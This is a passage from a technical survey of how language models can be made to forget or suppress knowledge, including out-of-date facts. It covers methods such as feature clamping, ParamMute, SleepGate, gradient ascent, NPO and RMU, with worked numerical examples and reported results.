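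Ordinary sparse autoencoders did badly. They are trained to reconstruct activations accurately, which favours whatever makes the activations vary most, such as grammar and the question-and-answer format. Giving a single author a separate feature barely improves reconstruction. In one model, the three strongest directions in the background data carried about 329 times as much squared signal as the three strongest directions left in the forget data after the researchers removed that background.

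Zehavi and colleagues therefore added a term to the training loss. They rewrote the facts about each author in many ways, then trained the autoencoder to give different versions of the same facts similar features and to give retained material different ones. With this method, the five most selective features for an author were on average 24.5 times as active on that author as on the background, compared with 1.9 times with ordinary training. Clamping based on these features damaged other knowledge much less, and roughly matched the better methods that retrain the weights. They tested only models with up to about 2 billion weights.

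A larger autoencoder may help too. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, trained autoencoders with between 4,000 and 64,000 features on four language models. They turned down each chosen feature according to how specific it was to an author, so the most specific kept about 2 per cent of its activity and the least specific kept all of it. The table gives the rise in loss on the forget set divided by the rise on the retain set, averaged over all layers.

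| Model | 4,000 features | 64,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (117 million weights) | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2 Medium (345 million) | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| GPT-2 Large (774 million) | 1.1 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 3.1 | 6.1 |

In the two larger models, autoencoders with more features made suppression more selective. The researchers attribute this to better separation, because the forget and retain sets shared fewer active features as the autoencoders grew. Larger autoencoders may also have harmed the retain set less by reconstructing the layer's activations more accurately. The researchers' program replaced those activations with the autoencoder's whole reconstruction, which Zehavi and colleagues found harms a model even before any feature is turned down. Zehavi and colleagues avoided this reconstruction error by subtracting only the unwanted features from the original activations.

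### Steering without an autoencoder

Training a sparse autoencoder takes a lot of time and computing power, and developers can sometimes do without one. In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) sort the forget set into groups of similar texts and calculate the model's average activations for each group. They remove the part of each average that points in the same direction as the average for the retain set. They then scale what remains, a direction v, to the usual length of the activations.

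When a user types a question, a small separate language model compares it with the groups. If none is similar enough, the main model answers normally. Otherwise, the program subtracts a fraction α of the relevant direction and restores the activations to their original length:

h′ = (h − αv) × ‖h‖ / ‖h − αv‖

If h is (3, 4), v is (5, 0) and α is 0.2, subtracting αv from h gives (2, 4). This is shorter than h, so the program scales it up to about (2.24, 4.47), which again has a length of 5. The program preserves the length because later layers can become unstable when signals grow or shrink.

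The researchers tested three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights, on the invented authors. General performance stayed within 0.01 of the original on a scale from 0 to 1, and preparation took 1 to 11 minutes on one graphics processor. To check whether the change in activations mattered, they kept the same gate but had it add an instruction to refuse instead. They measured forgetting on a scale from 0 to 1, based on the probability the model assigns to the correct answers. The refusal instruction scored 0.13, and the change in activations scored 0.68.

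Suppression came close to the retraining baseline only when the forget set was small. When the smallest model had to forget 1 per cent of the authors in its training data, a statistical test found no significant difference between its answers and those of a model trained without them (p = 0.77). At 5 per cent, the difference was clear (p = 0.001).

### Precision, cost and reversibility

| | Dampening | Task-vector subtraction | Feature clamping |
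|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Selected weights | Every weight that moved in fine-tuning | Activations in one layer |
| Preparation | Gradients for all the data once, then for each forget set | Fine-tuning on the unwanted material | An autoencoder, then a pass over sample texts without gradients |
| Extra work per answer | None | None | A small amount |
| How to undo it | Divide by the stored multipliers | Add the vector back | Remove the clamp |

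Feature clamping with a topic check has the best evidence for precision in language models, because it can leave unrelated inputs almost untouched. Its precision depends on finding suitable features, which is easier for a broad subject than for one person. Dampening is precise when the forget set is a distinct category, and less so when it overlaps with the retain set. Subtraction is the least targeted of the three. The methods were evaluated on different models and tests, so this is not a direct ranking.

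Clamping adds little work once an autoencoder exists. *PSF-Med* (2026), a study of a medical model that reads images and text, reports that clamping a single feature raised the time per answer from 624 to 636 milliseconds, and that the autoencoder occupied roughly 100 megabytes of memory. Dampening and subtraction add no time per answer, but dampening requires developers to store an importance value for every weight, which for a large language model means billions of extra numbers.

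A developer who keeps the right records can reverse all three edits. In the earlier example, dividing the dampened weight of 0.032 by its multiplier of 0.04 restores 0.8, apart from rounding. Pruning would have set the weight to zero, and division can't recover the old value from zero. If the developer destroys the multipliers and all copies of the original, nobody can reverse dampening this way, although a restoration test might still find the knowledge.

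A clamp is the easiest edit for an outsider to undo. Khoriaty and colleagues point out that anyone with the model's weights can run it without the clamp, so the method suits companies that keep their weights private. For models that others can download, *CRISP*, by Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, uses the features of a sparse autoencoder to guide a lasting change to the weights. This leaves no clamp for outsiders to remove, but the developer can no longer switch the edit off.

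## How can a model be made to ignore a fact that is out of date?

An out-of-date fact can come from the model's weights, because it was true when training ended, or from earlier in the text the model is reading, as when a hospital log lists a patient's blood pressure 20 times and only the last reading is current. Methods for suppressing stored facts often weaken feed-forward layers, which seem to hold much of a transformer's factual knowledge. Methods for ignoring old text mostly weaken attention to particular passages.

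### Stored facts and supplied documents

Argentina were the men's football world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) uses this as an example of a fact that a model can learn correctly and later get wrong. Developers could try to suppress the old fact with a forget set, but they would need a new set for every fact that changed. Showing the model the new fact is usually easier. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches for documents relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input. The model then has to answer from the document rather than from what it learned in training.

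Recent models usually accept a statement in the prompt even when it contradicts what they learned in training. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put 450 factual questions to five models, each with a sentence that stated a false answer as fact. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the false answer 99 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 did so 98 per cent of the time. When the models gave their own answer before seeing the false one, the rates fell to 85 and 84 per cent. Well-known facts were the hardest to override. After giving its own answer, Llama 4 Maverick switched to the false one for 85 per cent of the most obscure subjects but only 54 per cent of the most famous. Facts like the name of a world champion may therefore be harder to correct, because a model will have seen them many times in training.

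Small changes of wording can also affect whether a model relies on its memory or on the prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues gave 31 openly available models false statements, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital. Replacing a plain question with the opening "Of course, the capital of Poland is" changed how often one model relied on memory by at least 80 percentage points. On average, larger models relied on memory more. Training after pretraining had no consistent effect. It made the Qwen3 models rely on memory less and one group of Ministral models rely on it more.

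### Muting the layers behind stored answers

In *ParamMute*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to make a model follow a document over its stored knowledge more reliably by switching off some of its feed-forward layers. To choose the layers, they first looked for those that contribute most when an answer contradicts the document. They asked an 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 questions from six public collections, repeating each question several times without providing a document. If the same answer came up at least half the time, they treated it as the model's stored answer. They then had two other models, GPT-4o and GLM-4-plus, compare it with a document that contained the right answer, and labelled it "unfaithful" if both found a conflict.

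Next, they measured how active each feed-forward layer was during each answer by taking the share of its neurons with an activation above zero, averaged over the answer's tokens. For every layer, they subtracted the average for answers that agreed with the document from the average for answers that contradicted it. Most layers showed hardly any difference, but some in the middle and later parts of the network were consistently more active when the answer contradicted the document.

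ParamMute takes the eight layers with the largest differences, out of 32, and multiplies all their activations by a number λ between 0 and 1:

FF(x) = λ × f(x · k₁) v₁ + λ × f(x · k₂) v₂ + …

This gate scales the output of a whole feed-forward layer by a factor λ. Huang and colleagues got the best results with λ at 0, which removes the layer's output (ablation). The network still works because each layer adds its output to a running signal, which passes an ablated layer unchanged.

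To test whether the layers caused the contradictory answers, the researchers muted them, and those answers became less likely. This is weak evidence on its own, since switching off a quarter of a model's feed-forward layers could make almost any answer less likely. Comparisons with other layers are more informative, but they also involve the second half of the method, further training.

### What the added training does

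The muted model trains on questions with documents and right answers, using two losses with equal weight. One is the ordinary loss for giving the right answer when the document is present. The other is

max(0, γ − log P(answer with document) + log P(answer without document))

Here γ is a margin that the developers choose. Suppose γ is 1 and the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 with the document and 0.3 without it. The difference between the logarithms is 0.69, so the loss is 0.31. The loss is zero when the document makes the right answer at least 2.7 times as likely.

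Training can reduce this loss by making the model better at using the document or worse at answering from memory. Both seem to have happened. Without a document, the finished model assigned extremely low probability to the right answers. Such a model might suit a system that always supplies a document, but not a general chatbot that must answer many questions from memory.

The scores below are averages over the six collections, for questions on which the stored answer was wrong.

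| Version of the model | Answers matching the document | Answers matching the stored fact |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 63.4% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning with documents | 67.8% | 6.8% |
| Muting only | 68.6% | 6.3% |
| Added training only | 69.5% | 7.0% |
| Both (ParamMute) | 69.5% | 6.2% |

ParamMute improved on the unchanged model by about 6 points, but ordinary fine-tuning achieved more than two-thirds of that gain. With the added training, muting barely changed how often the model followed the document. It mainly cut stored answers, from 7.0 to 6.2 per cent. On another test, in which the documents contained deliberately false facts, ParamMute raised agreement with the document by an average of 55 points, compared with 52 for ordinary fine-tuning.

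Huang and colleagues also muted other parts of the model, with the rest of the procedure unchanged.

| Part muted | Answers matching the document | Answers matching the stored fact |
|---|---|---|
| The eight chosen feed-forward layers | 69.5% | 6.2% |
| Random feed-forward layers | 67.7% | 7.2% |
| Feed-forward layers in the middle | 67.1% | 6.9% |
| Early feed-forward layers | 62.3% | 7.2% |
| Attention layers | 68.4% | 6.8% |
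| Attention and feed-forward layers together | 62.5% | 6.0% |
| Selected individual weights | 68.7% | 6.7% |

Both the choice and the number of layers matter. Muting the chosen layers made the model give fewer stored answers with no downside, but muting random layers gave worse results on both measures than muting none. When the researchers muted ten layers, agreement with the document dropped sharply, probably because some of those layers help the model read the document.

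### Why a fixed switch can fail

ParamMute mutes the same eight layers for every question, which makes sense if each part of a network has a fixed role. Some earlier researchers assumed this about attention heads, the units within an attention layer that each detect their own kind of connection between words. They described "memory heads", which favour stored answers, and "context heads", which favour answers in the text.

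Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that an attention head's role can depend on what the model is reading. They asked a small Gemma model for the capitals of countries after giving it either a single false sentence or a paragraph of convincing but false evidence. They then switched off one head at a time.

When a single sentence gave the false answer, switching off any one of four influential attention heads made the model more likely to repeat it, by 11 to 18 percentage points, so those heads had been promoting the memorised answer. When a paragraph gave the false answer, switching off either of two of the same heads made the model less likely to repeat it, by 13 and 17 points, so those two had been promoting the answer in the text. A developer who had tested only single sentences would have switched off all four heads to make the model follow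 documents. On longer documents, switching off two of them would have made the model less likely to follow the text, counteracting the effect of switching off the other two.

Switching off too many heads can also undo part of the gain. In the paragraph setting, the model gave the true capital a probability of 0.03. Switching off the head whose removal helped most raised this to 0.12, and switching off the top three raised it to 0.24. Switching off the top ten lowered it to 0.14, even though removing each one alone had helped. Each change alters the signals that later heads receive, which can change what those heads do.

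Li and colleagues designed JuICE ("Just Run Twice") to avoid both problems. It uses only heads that have the desired effect in every setting tested. The program records those heads' outputs during a normal run of the model. During a second run, it adds scaled copies of the recorded outputs to the heads' new ones. Because the copies come from an undisturbed run, one change does not distort the next. The method can make the model rely more on either its memory or the text.

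JuICE can also help when the weights contain two conflicting facts. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) reports that JuICE had success rates of 84 to 99 per cent on invented biographies, and that changing selected attention heads worked better than changing whole layers.

None of this shows that ParamMute's eight layers change roles. ParamMute used the same layers throughout, and it made stored answers rarer in all six question sets and raised agreement with the document in five. But in those tests the model was supposed to follow the document. If a search returns an irrelevant or unreliable page, the stored answer may be the better one, and a fixed setting cannot take that into account.

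### Gates that respond to the question

Several members of the ParamMute team have since replaced the fixed switch with a learned gate. In *SPARK*, by Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), every feed-forward layer has one, and the program recalculates it for each piece of text the model writes:

gate = c × S(w · h + b)

Here h is the signal entering the layer, w and b are learned, and S maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The constant c lets the gate rise above 1, so the gate can strengthen stored knowledge as well as weaken it. If c is 2, for example, the gate can take any value between 0 and 2. Training starts with every gate at 1, so at first the model behaves as it did without them.

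Nobody can label the correct gate setting for each word, so the program lets the model write whole answers, scores them against the right ones and adjusts the gates to make high-scoring answers more likely. The original weights stay frozen. The gates add about 0.01 per cent to the number of trainable weights, and the researchers report gains of up to 3.5 per cent over competing methods on standard question-answering tests.

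*CoRect* (Ma, Zhang and Nie, 2026) selects layers separately for each question and needs no training. Ma and colleagues studied 500 questions on which a model's memory conflicted with a document, and converted the signal at every layer into a provisional answer. In 282 cases, the right answer ranked first at some layer but was not the final answer. In 128 of those, it lost its lead only at the last layer. The document had evidently influenced the model, but later processing reversed the effect. Ma and colleagues attribute this to certain feed-forward layers, though they accept that some ranking changes may be a normal part of reasoning.

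To find the responsible layers, their program runs the model once with the full text and once with only the instructions. It looks for a word that the full text makes more likely and that the model attends to in the document. It then finds the feed-forward layers whose output lowers that word's score, and removes only the part of the output that lowers it. Suppose a layer adds (3, −2) to the running signal, and the word's score depends only on the second number. The program changes the output to (3, 0). ParamMute would have changed it to (0, 0), which also removes any other effect the 3 had.

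### When the old value is in the text

A model can also go wrong when its prompt contains both the old fact and the current one. Psychologists have long studied proactive interference, in which older information makes newer information harder for people to recall. Wang and Sun (2025) adapted a test of it for language models in *Unable to Forget*. They gave the models a stream of updates to 46 categories, such as "visual art: Pollock" and later "visual art: Basquiat". Each category received 3 to 400 values in turn, and the models had to report the last one for each category.

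Accuracy fell log-linearly, dropping by roughly the same amount each time the number of updates doubled. It fell most slowly in the largest models. The wrong answers were mainly earlier values from the same category, but at the highest numbers of updates, models increasingly gave values that had never appeared.

More updates also make the text longer, so length alone might have caused the decline. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Context Changes* by comparing texts of equal length with and without repeated updates. A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights stayed almost perfect when nothing had been updated and got steadily worse as old values accumulated. In 331 of its 333 errors, it gave an old value of the item in question.

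Telling a model to forget hardly helps. Wang and Sun inserted the instruction "Forget all the previous updates" for particular categories, as in directed forgetting experiments. With 100 updates, accuracy improved by less than 10 points, and the remaining errors clustered around values that came just before the instruction. It worked better to insert a fake exchange in which a user asked for the current values and an assistant answered, followed by a new request with the remaining updates. With this break, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well on 150 updates as it normally did on 30 to 45. But the break reduces the influence of everything before it, including facts that are still true.

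### Old values interfere more than new ones

In retroactive interference, newer information makes older information harder to recall; in proactive interference, older information makes newer information harder to recall. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) compared the two in 39 models. The models read the same streams of updates in both conditions and were then asked for either the first value in each category or the last. With 300 values per category, they averaged 25 per cent on the first value but only 3 per cent on the last.

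Chattaraj and Raj combined each model's accuracy at six levels, from 3 to 300 values, into a score with a maximum of about 188. All 39 models scored higher on first values than on last ones, by an average of 69.5 points. People in comparable experiments usually show the opposite pattern, because new learning disrupts their older memories more than the reverse.

The size of the gap varied widely between models. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 178 for first values and 170 for last ones, while OpenAI's o1 scored 186 and 22. A model would score 22 if it answered perfectly with 3 values per category and got everything wrong with 10 or more. Interference alone would be an unlikely cause of such a sudden collapse in a model that could recall the first of 300 values perfectly. Many of the errors across all the models were failures to give any value, so unfinished or badly formatted answers may have contributed.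 The direction of the gap is well established in this test, but its measured average size may be too high.

Wang and Sun found that larger models resisted old values better, whereas Chattaraj and Raj found that size predicted recall of first values but not of last ones. Chattaraj and Raj's test of size is rough because they included more models that use only part of their weights for each word and had to estimate the size of many commercial models.

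Newer models have largely overcome the simple version of the problem. In Guo and colleagues' tests with 256 old values, GPT-4o gave an old value in 32 of 36 attempts, while GPT-5 and a Gemini model were right every time. They then wrote warehouse and software logs with 2,048 operations, in which items repeatedly changed places. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 9 of 40 questions about the final state and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, although nine of Claude's attempts ran out of space. Both models answered all 40 correctly when the log simply listed the final state. Each move depends on the ones before it, so the logs also test long chains of reasoning, and the failures are not due to interference alone.

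### How old values win

An attention head gives each earlier position in the text a score, and turns the scores into shares of its attention just as a model turns logits into probabilities. Old values can therefore win through numbers. Suppose the current value has a score of 2 and every old value has a score of 0. The current value's share of the attention is

e² / (e² + k)

where k is the number of old values. With one old value, the current value gets 88 per cent of the attention. With ten it gets 42 per cent, and with 50 it gets 13 per cent, although its own score hasn't changed.

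The current value remains in the network when this happens. Guo and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal signals, to identify the current value. Even when Qwen answered with an old value, the probe assigned the current one an average probability of 85 per cent. With shuffled labels, the figure was 6 per cent or less. The model's attention was also weighted more towards old values when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly.

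To test whether the attention caused the mistakes, the researchers raised the current value's score in selected heads and lowered the scores of the old values by the same amount. In the example with 50 old values, a change of 2 in each direction would raise the current value's share of attention from 13 to 89 per cent. For most models, they adjusted the size of the change to each text. They also tried adding a reminder of the current value before the question.

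| Model | Unchanged | Attention changed | Reminder added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion weights | 16% | 95% | 99% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 28% | 93% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 42% | 89% | 65% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 5% | 81% | 98% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 47% | 92% | 83% |

The models kept at least 98 per cent of the answers they had originally got right. Changing attention to random positions or in random heads did not work nearly as well, which is strong evidence that misdirected attention causes many of the errors. A change of fixed size was less reliable. It raised a 7-billion-weight Qwen model from 38 to 69 per cent, but a 14-billion-weight one only from 41 to 42 per cent.

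In all these tests, however, a separate program had worked out which value was current. A developer with such a program could put its answer in a reminder, which worked better for the Qwen and Mistral models. A more useful system would have to recognise old values by itself.

### SleepGate

*Learning to Forget: Sleep-Inspired Memory Consolidation* (Xie, 2026) describes SleepGate, a system that works on the key-value cache, the temporary memory in which a transformer keeps the text it has read. The name comes from the theory that sleep helps the brain by weakening connections it no longer needs. SleepGate periodically pauses to review the cache, either after a set amount of text or sooner if attention has become thinly spread or too many entries look out of date.

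The review starts with conflict tagging. SleepGate gives every entry a signature, a list of numbers meant to represent what the entry is about but not the value it contains. Two blood pressure readings should have similar signatures even if their values differ. If a later entry's signature is similar enough to an earlier one's, the program tags the earlier entry as superseded.

A small network then gives each entry a retention score r between 0 and 1. It takes into account the tag, the entry's age and content, how much attention the entry has received, and a summary of the recent text. A low r means that the entry is probably stale. The program turns r into a bias, which it adds to the entry's attention score:

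bias = β × log r

Xie set β to 5. If r is 1, the bias is 0 and the score doesn't change. If r is 0.01, the bias is 5 × (−4.6), or about −23. Before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1, adding the bias to an entry's score multiplies its weight by e to the power of the bias, which equals r^β, or r⁵ here. An entry keeps 59 per cent of its unscaled weight if r is 0.9, 3 per cent if r is 0.5, and a ten-billionth if r is 0.01.

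Suppose one current value and ten old ones all have the same attention score. The current value gets 9 per cent of the attention. If the old values each have an r of 0.5 and the current one has an r of 1, its share rises to 76 per cent. If the old values each have an r of 0.01, they have practically no influence, although they are still in the cache.

SleepGate can also delete stale entries or merge related ones into a summary, but the experiments used only the bias. Xie trained a tiny transformer with 793,000 weights, plus about 124,000 for SleepGate, on made-up sequences. Each sequence listed 1 to 30 successive values for one item, and the model then had to give the latest. The first column below shows the number of values, which Xie calls the depth.

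| Depth | SleepGate: correct | SleepGate: old value | Ordinary transformer: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.5% | 0% | 8% |
| 2 | 99% | 0.5% | 9% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 0% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 97% | 3.5% | 2% |
| 15 | 73.5% | 23.5% | 3% |
| 20 | 30.5% | 55.5% | 1.5% |
| 30 | 16.5% | 62% | 2.5% |

An answer can count as both correct and old if the same value came up twice. Xie also tested four other ways of managing the cache, such as keeping only the most recent entries, and none scored above 18 per cent at any depth. The worst was H₂O, which keeps the entries that have received the most attention. Xie suggests that these tend to be the old values, because they have been in the cache longest.

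Much of SleepGate's large advantage over the other methods cannot be due to interference. At a depth of 1 there is no old value to ignore, yet the ordinary transformer was right only 8 per cent of the time, compared with 82.5 per cent for SleepGate. The ordinary model had hardly learned to look up values. Both models trained for the same number of passes through the data, but SleepGate's training included an extra loss for retrieving the current value, while the other models had only the ordinary loss for predicting the next item. A fairer test would give every model the same extra loss.

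SleepGate's failures at greater depth are also hard to explain. Xie suggests that small amounts of attention leak to each of 29 old values and together overwhelm the current one, but if each keeps a ten-billionth of its weight, the total is only about three billionths. More probably, the gate gave some old values a high r or the current value a low one. Xie also suggests that the signatures were too short to tell 30 similar entries apart. The training schedule may have contributed too, since it reached sequences of 30 values only at the end.

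SleepGate shows that a small network can learn to recognise and suppress stale entries in simple, artificial sequences. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that a similar bias could work in much larger models if the stale entries could be identified. Identifying them is harder in ordinary writing, because a correction may share few words with the statement it replaces, as when "The meeting is on Tuesday" is followed by "Actually, let's say Thursday". Sentences on the same topic may also not be meant to replace each other, such as one about last year's prices and one about this year's.

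### Forget gates

The idea of a learned gate on memory is much older than the transformer. A recurrent network reads a text one step at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size. In a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a design from the 1990s, a forget gate controls how much of that memory survives each step:

new memory = f × old memory + i × new information

The network calculates both gates, f and i, from the current input and its previous output. If f is 0.1 for a particular number in the memory, a tenth of the old value remains after that step and a hundredth after two such steps. A network can learn to close the forget gate when an update arrives and keep it open the rest of the time.

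Some newer alternatives to standard attention bring back this kind of forgetting. Mamba, for example, compresses everything it has processed into a fixed-size memory and uses the current input to determine how much to keep. This limits how many old values can accumulate, but the model can no longer access individual earlier words. SleepGate keeps the transformer's full record and changes only how much attention each entry receives.

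The difference matters if a doctor asks for the latest blood pressure reading and then for the first one. An LSTM that has closed its forget gate on the first reading cannot get it back without reading the log again. SleepGate's bias leaves the first reading in the cache, and the program can make it available again by removing the bias.

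## Can training push unwanted knowledge down?

SleepGate's bias keeps information retrievable, which suits a blood pressure reading that a doctor may ask for again. Developers who want a model to stop explaining how to make a virus more dangerous have no reason to keep that knowledge retrievable. They can train the model to forget it, which changes the weights. Unlike dampening, this method doesn't need a rule for choosing which weights to shrink. Developers write a loss that falls as the model forgets, and training finds the weight changes that reduce it.

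Xu and colleagues describe most such methods as minimising a single sum:

L = λ₁ × L_forget + λ₂ × L_retain + γ × (distance from the original model)

The retain term protects performance on the retain set, and the optional last term discourages large changes. The numbers λ₁, λ₂ and γ set how much each term counts. The methods differ mainly in the forget term.

### Gradient ascent

The simplest forget term reverses ordinary training. A language model normally learns by minimising −log P(y | x), where P(y | x) is the probability it gives to the correct text y after the prompt x. Gradient ascent removes the minus sign on the forget set:

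L_forget = average of log P(y | x)

Raising the loss on the forget set makes the correct text less likely. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Negative Preference Optimization* that training on this set lowered the loss, so raising it again should roughly undo the training.

In ordinary training, each step raises the correct answer's logit in proportion to 1 − P, so the steps shrink as the answer becomes more likely. Gradient ascent lowers the logit in the same proportion, so its steps grow as the answer becomes less likely. In the earlier example, the old answer starts with a probability of 0.73, and the first step is proportional to 0.27. Once the probability has fallen to 0.01, the step is proportional to 0.99, and it stays near 1 from then on. Because log P has no lower limit, gradient ascent never reaches an end point.

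Pushing knowledge down also damages whatever else depends on the same weights. Zhang and colleagues applied gradient ascent to a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model that had learned about the 200 invented authors in TOFU. When they tried to make it forget 5 per cent of the authors, its general performance quickly fell to zero and it wrote gibberish, a failure they call catastrophic collapse.

Collapse also makes the model less like the retraining baseline, which answers questions about the forgotten authors with fluent but wrong guesses. When the model had to forget 1 per cent of the authors, it matched the retrained model best at the sixth update, and the match then worsened sharply. A developer would have to stop training at the best update, and Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in when that occurred.

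### Negative preference optimisation

Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues proposed as a remedy, weakens the push on text that the model has already become unlikely to produce. They adapted it from a method that trains chatbots on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO treats the forget set as rejected answers and does without preferred ones. Its forget term is

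L_forget = average of (2/β) × log(1 + (P/P₀)^β)

Here P is the current probability of the text, P₀ is its probability under a frozen copy of the original model, and β is a constant. This term can't fall below zero. Its gradient equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by

2P^β / (P^β + P₀^β)

With β at 1, this multiplier is 1 at the start of training. It drops to 0.18 when the text is a tenth as likely as it was originally, and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely. As β approaches zero, the multiplier stays close to 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

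In the table, we compare the two methods on an example where the old answer has a logit of 3 and the new answer has a logit of 2. We assume each update acts directly on the logits, with a step size of 0.1 and β set to 1. The gap is the old answer's logit minus the new answer's.

| Updates | Gap, gradient ascent | P(old), gradient ascent | Gap, NPO | P(old), NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 73% | 1 | 73% |
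| 100 | −16 | 1 in 10 million | −3.5 | 2.9% |
| 1,000 | −196 | Practically 0 | −6.3 | 0.2% |

After 100 updates of gradient ascent, no user would see the old answer, yet the next 900 updates move the logits more than ten times as far as the first 100 did. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple classifier. Its distance from the original grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO, so NPO slows the drift without stopping it.

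On TOFU, only versions of NPO passed a statistical test of similarity to the retrained model when the forget set contained 5 per cent of the authors. At 10 per cent, NPO combined with a retain loss was the only method that passed while largely preserving general performance. With the two losses weighted carefully, it also passed at 50 and 90 per cent. Up to a point, the retain loss also improved forgetting, probably because it preserved the ordinary form of an answer while NPO removed the facts.

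Passing means only that the test found no clear difference. Zhang and colleagues also compared the methods at the point in training where each came closest to the retrained model. A developer without a retrained model cannot identify that point. This matters less for NPO, whose results levelled off, than for gradient ascent.

Both methods calculate their loss from the model's output probabilities and send the gradient back through the network, so they can change weights in any layer. Neither specifies what the model should produce instead. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) points out that the lost probability may go to a few alternatives or spread over many, or the predictions may just get worse.

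Their own method includes a stopping rule. At each position in a text to be forgotten, the rule compares the original next token (a word or piece of a word) with the model's most likely alternatives. Training stops once enough positions have an original token that no longer dominates the alternatives. Suppose that at 18 of a sentence's 20 positions, the original token has at most half the probability it shares with those alternatives. The model's chance of reproducing the whole sentence is then at most 0.5¹⁸, about one in 260,000. This limit applies only to exact copying, so the model might still state the same fact in other words.

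Developers can also push down only particular tokens. *LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2026) applies NPO only to invented names of software packages, which criminals can register and fill with malicious code. The method also reinforces real package names and keeps the rest of the text close to the model's usual output. Since nobody can list every false name in advance, it repeatedly searches for new prompts that produce them. The model invented 88 per cent fewer packages and did as well as before on standard coding tests.

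### Steering internal signals with RMU

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which served earlier as a comparison for feature clamping, acts on a model's activations during training. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, designed it to remove hazardous knowledge with this loss:

L = average of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² over the forget set + α × average of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² over the retain set

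Here h(x) is the list of activations at one chosen layer, and h₀(x) is the same list in a frozen copy of the original model. The direction u is random, has length 1 and stays fixed throughout training. The constant c sets how large the activations should become, and α sets the strength of the retain term.

Suppose one hazardous sentence produces the activations (3, 4) and another produces (4, −3). If u is (0.8, 0.6) and c is 50, training pulls both towards (40, 30). The activations on hazardous text are then ten times their original size and no longer distinguish one sentence from the other. On harmless text, the retain term keeps the activations where they were.

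Li and colleagues found that they needed to change only the feed-forward weights in the chosen layer and the two before it. This leaves all other weights unchanged, including any that hold hazardous facts. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes a version in which developers choose the layers separately, which lets them control how localised the change is.

An earlier version of the method steered activations towards those a novice's text might produce. Further experiments showed that the method worked by increasing the activations' size and that the direction hardly mattered, so Li and colleagues switched to a random direction. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, argue that the steered activations make the later layers' predictions more random, which leads to wrong or nonsensical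 answers. They also found that training fails to reach its target if c is smaller than the activations' existing size, which tends to happen in middle and later layers. Setting c in proportion to the activations' size made the method work in most layers.

Li and colleagues tested RMU on Zephyr, a chat model with 7 billion weights. They compared it with dampening, which they adapted for text, and with LLMU, which combines gradient ascent with training on random answers. Guessing would score 25 per cent on each test they used.

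| Version of Zephyr | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | General knowledge | Virology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 63.7% | 44.0% | 58.1% | 52.4% |
| LLMU | 59.5% | 39.5% | 44.7% | 37.4% |
| Dampening | 50.2% | 35.0% | 40.7% | 38.0% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 57.1% | 25.9% |

RMU came closest to chance on the hazardous questions and did the least damage overall. However, the model also lost practically all ability to answer virology questions from an ordinary exam. Li and colleagues had used general encyclopaedia articles as the retain set, because retaining harmless biology papers tended to teach the model the unwanted material again. As a result, the loss did not distinguish ordinary virology from the dangerous kind.

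They recommend RMU for companies that keep their weights private. When they fine-tuned an RMU model on the cybersecurity forget set, its score on hazardous questions recovered. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* found that removing the added "junk" from the internal signals restored much, but not all, of the hazardous knowledge.

### Suppression during pretraining

Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, so its developers need suppression that survives further training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested whether suppression lasts longer if it is applied during the model's initial training. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and biology as the related subject that the model should retain.

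The researchers began by filtering a large collection of educational web pages. A classifier scored the pages for medical content, and the researchers removed the highest-scoring ones until they had cut 20 per cent of the text. In a test sample, this threshold caught 99 per cent of medical pages, but more than half of the pages it removed were not medical. For the forget set, they took only the highest-scoring part of the removed material, equal to 5 per cent of the original text. About 94 per cent of the pages above this stricter threshold were medical. A stricter threshold makes sense for the forget set because the model trains against every page in it, while a page filtered out by mistake is only left out of training.

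The model then trains on the filtered text as usual. Once every 50 steps, the program takes a single gradient ascent step on the forget set at five times the usual learning rate (three times for the largest model). The method uses no separate retain loss, because the ordinary steps in between repair damage to other knowledge. The extra steps add about 2 per cent to the computation.

Glarou and Jaggi also tried six other forget losses on their smallest model, such as pulling its medical predictions towards uniform guesses or those of a weaker model. Gradient ascent gave the best balance between lasting suppression and general performance. They suggest that gradient ascent works well here because ordinary training keeps teaching the model useful predictions, so the forget loss does not need to specify any.

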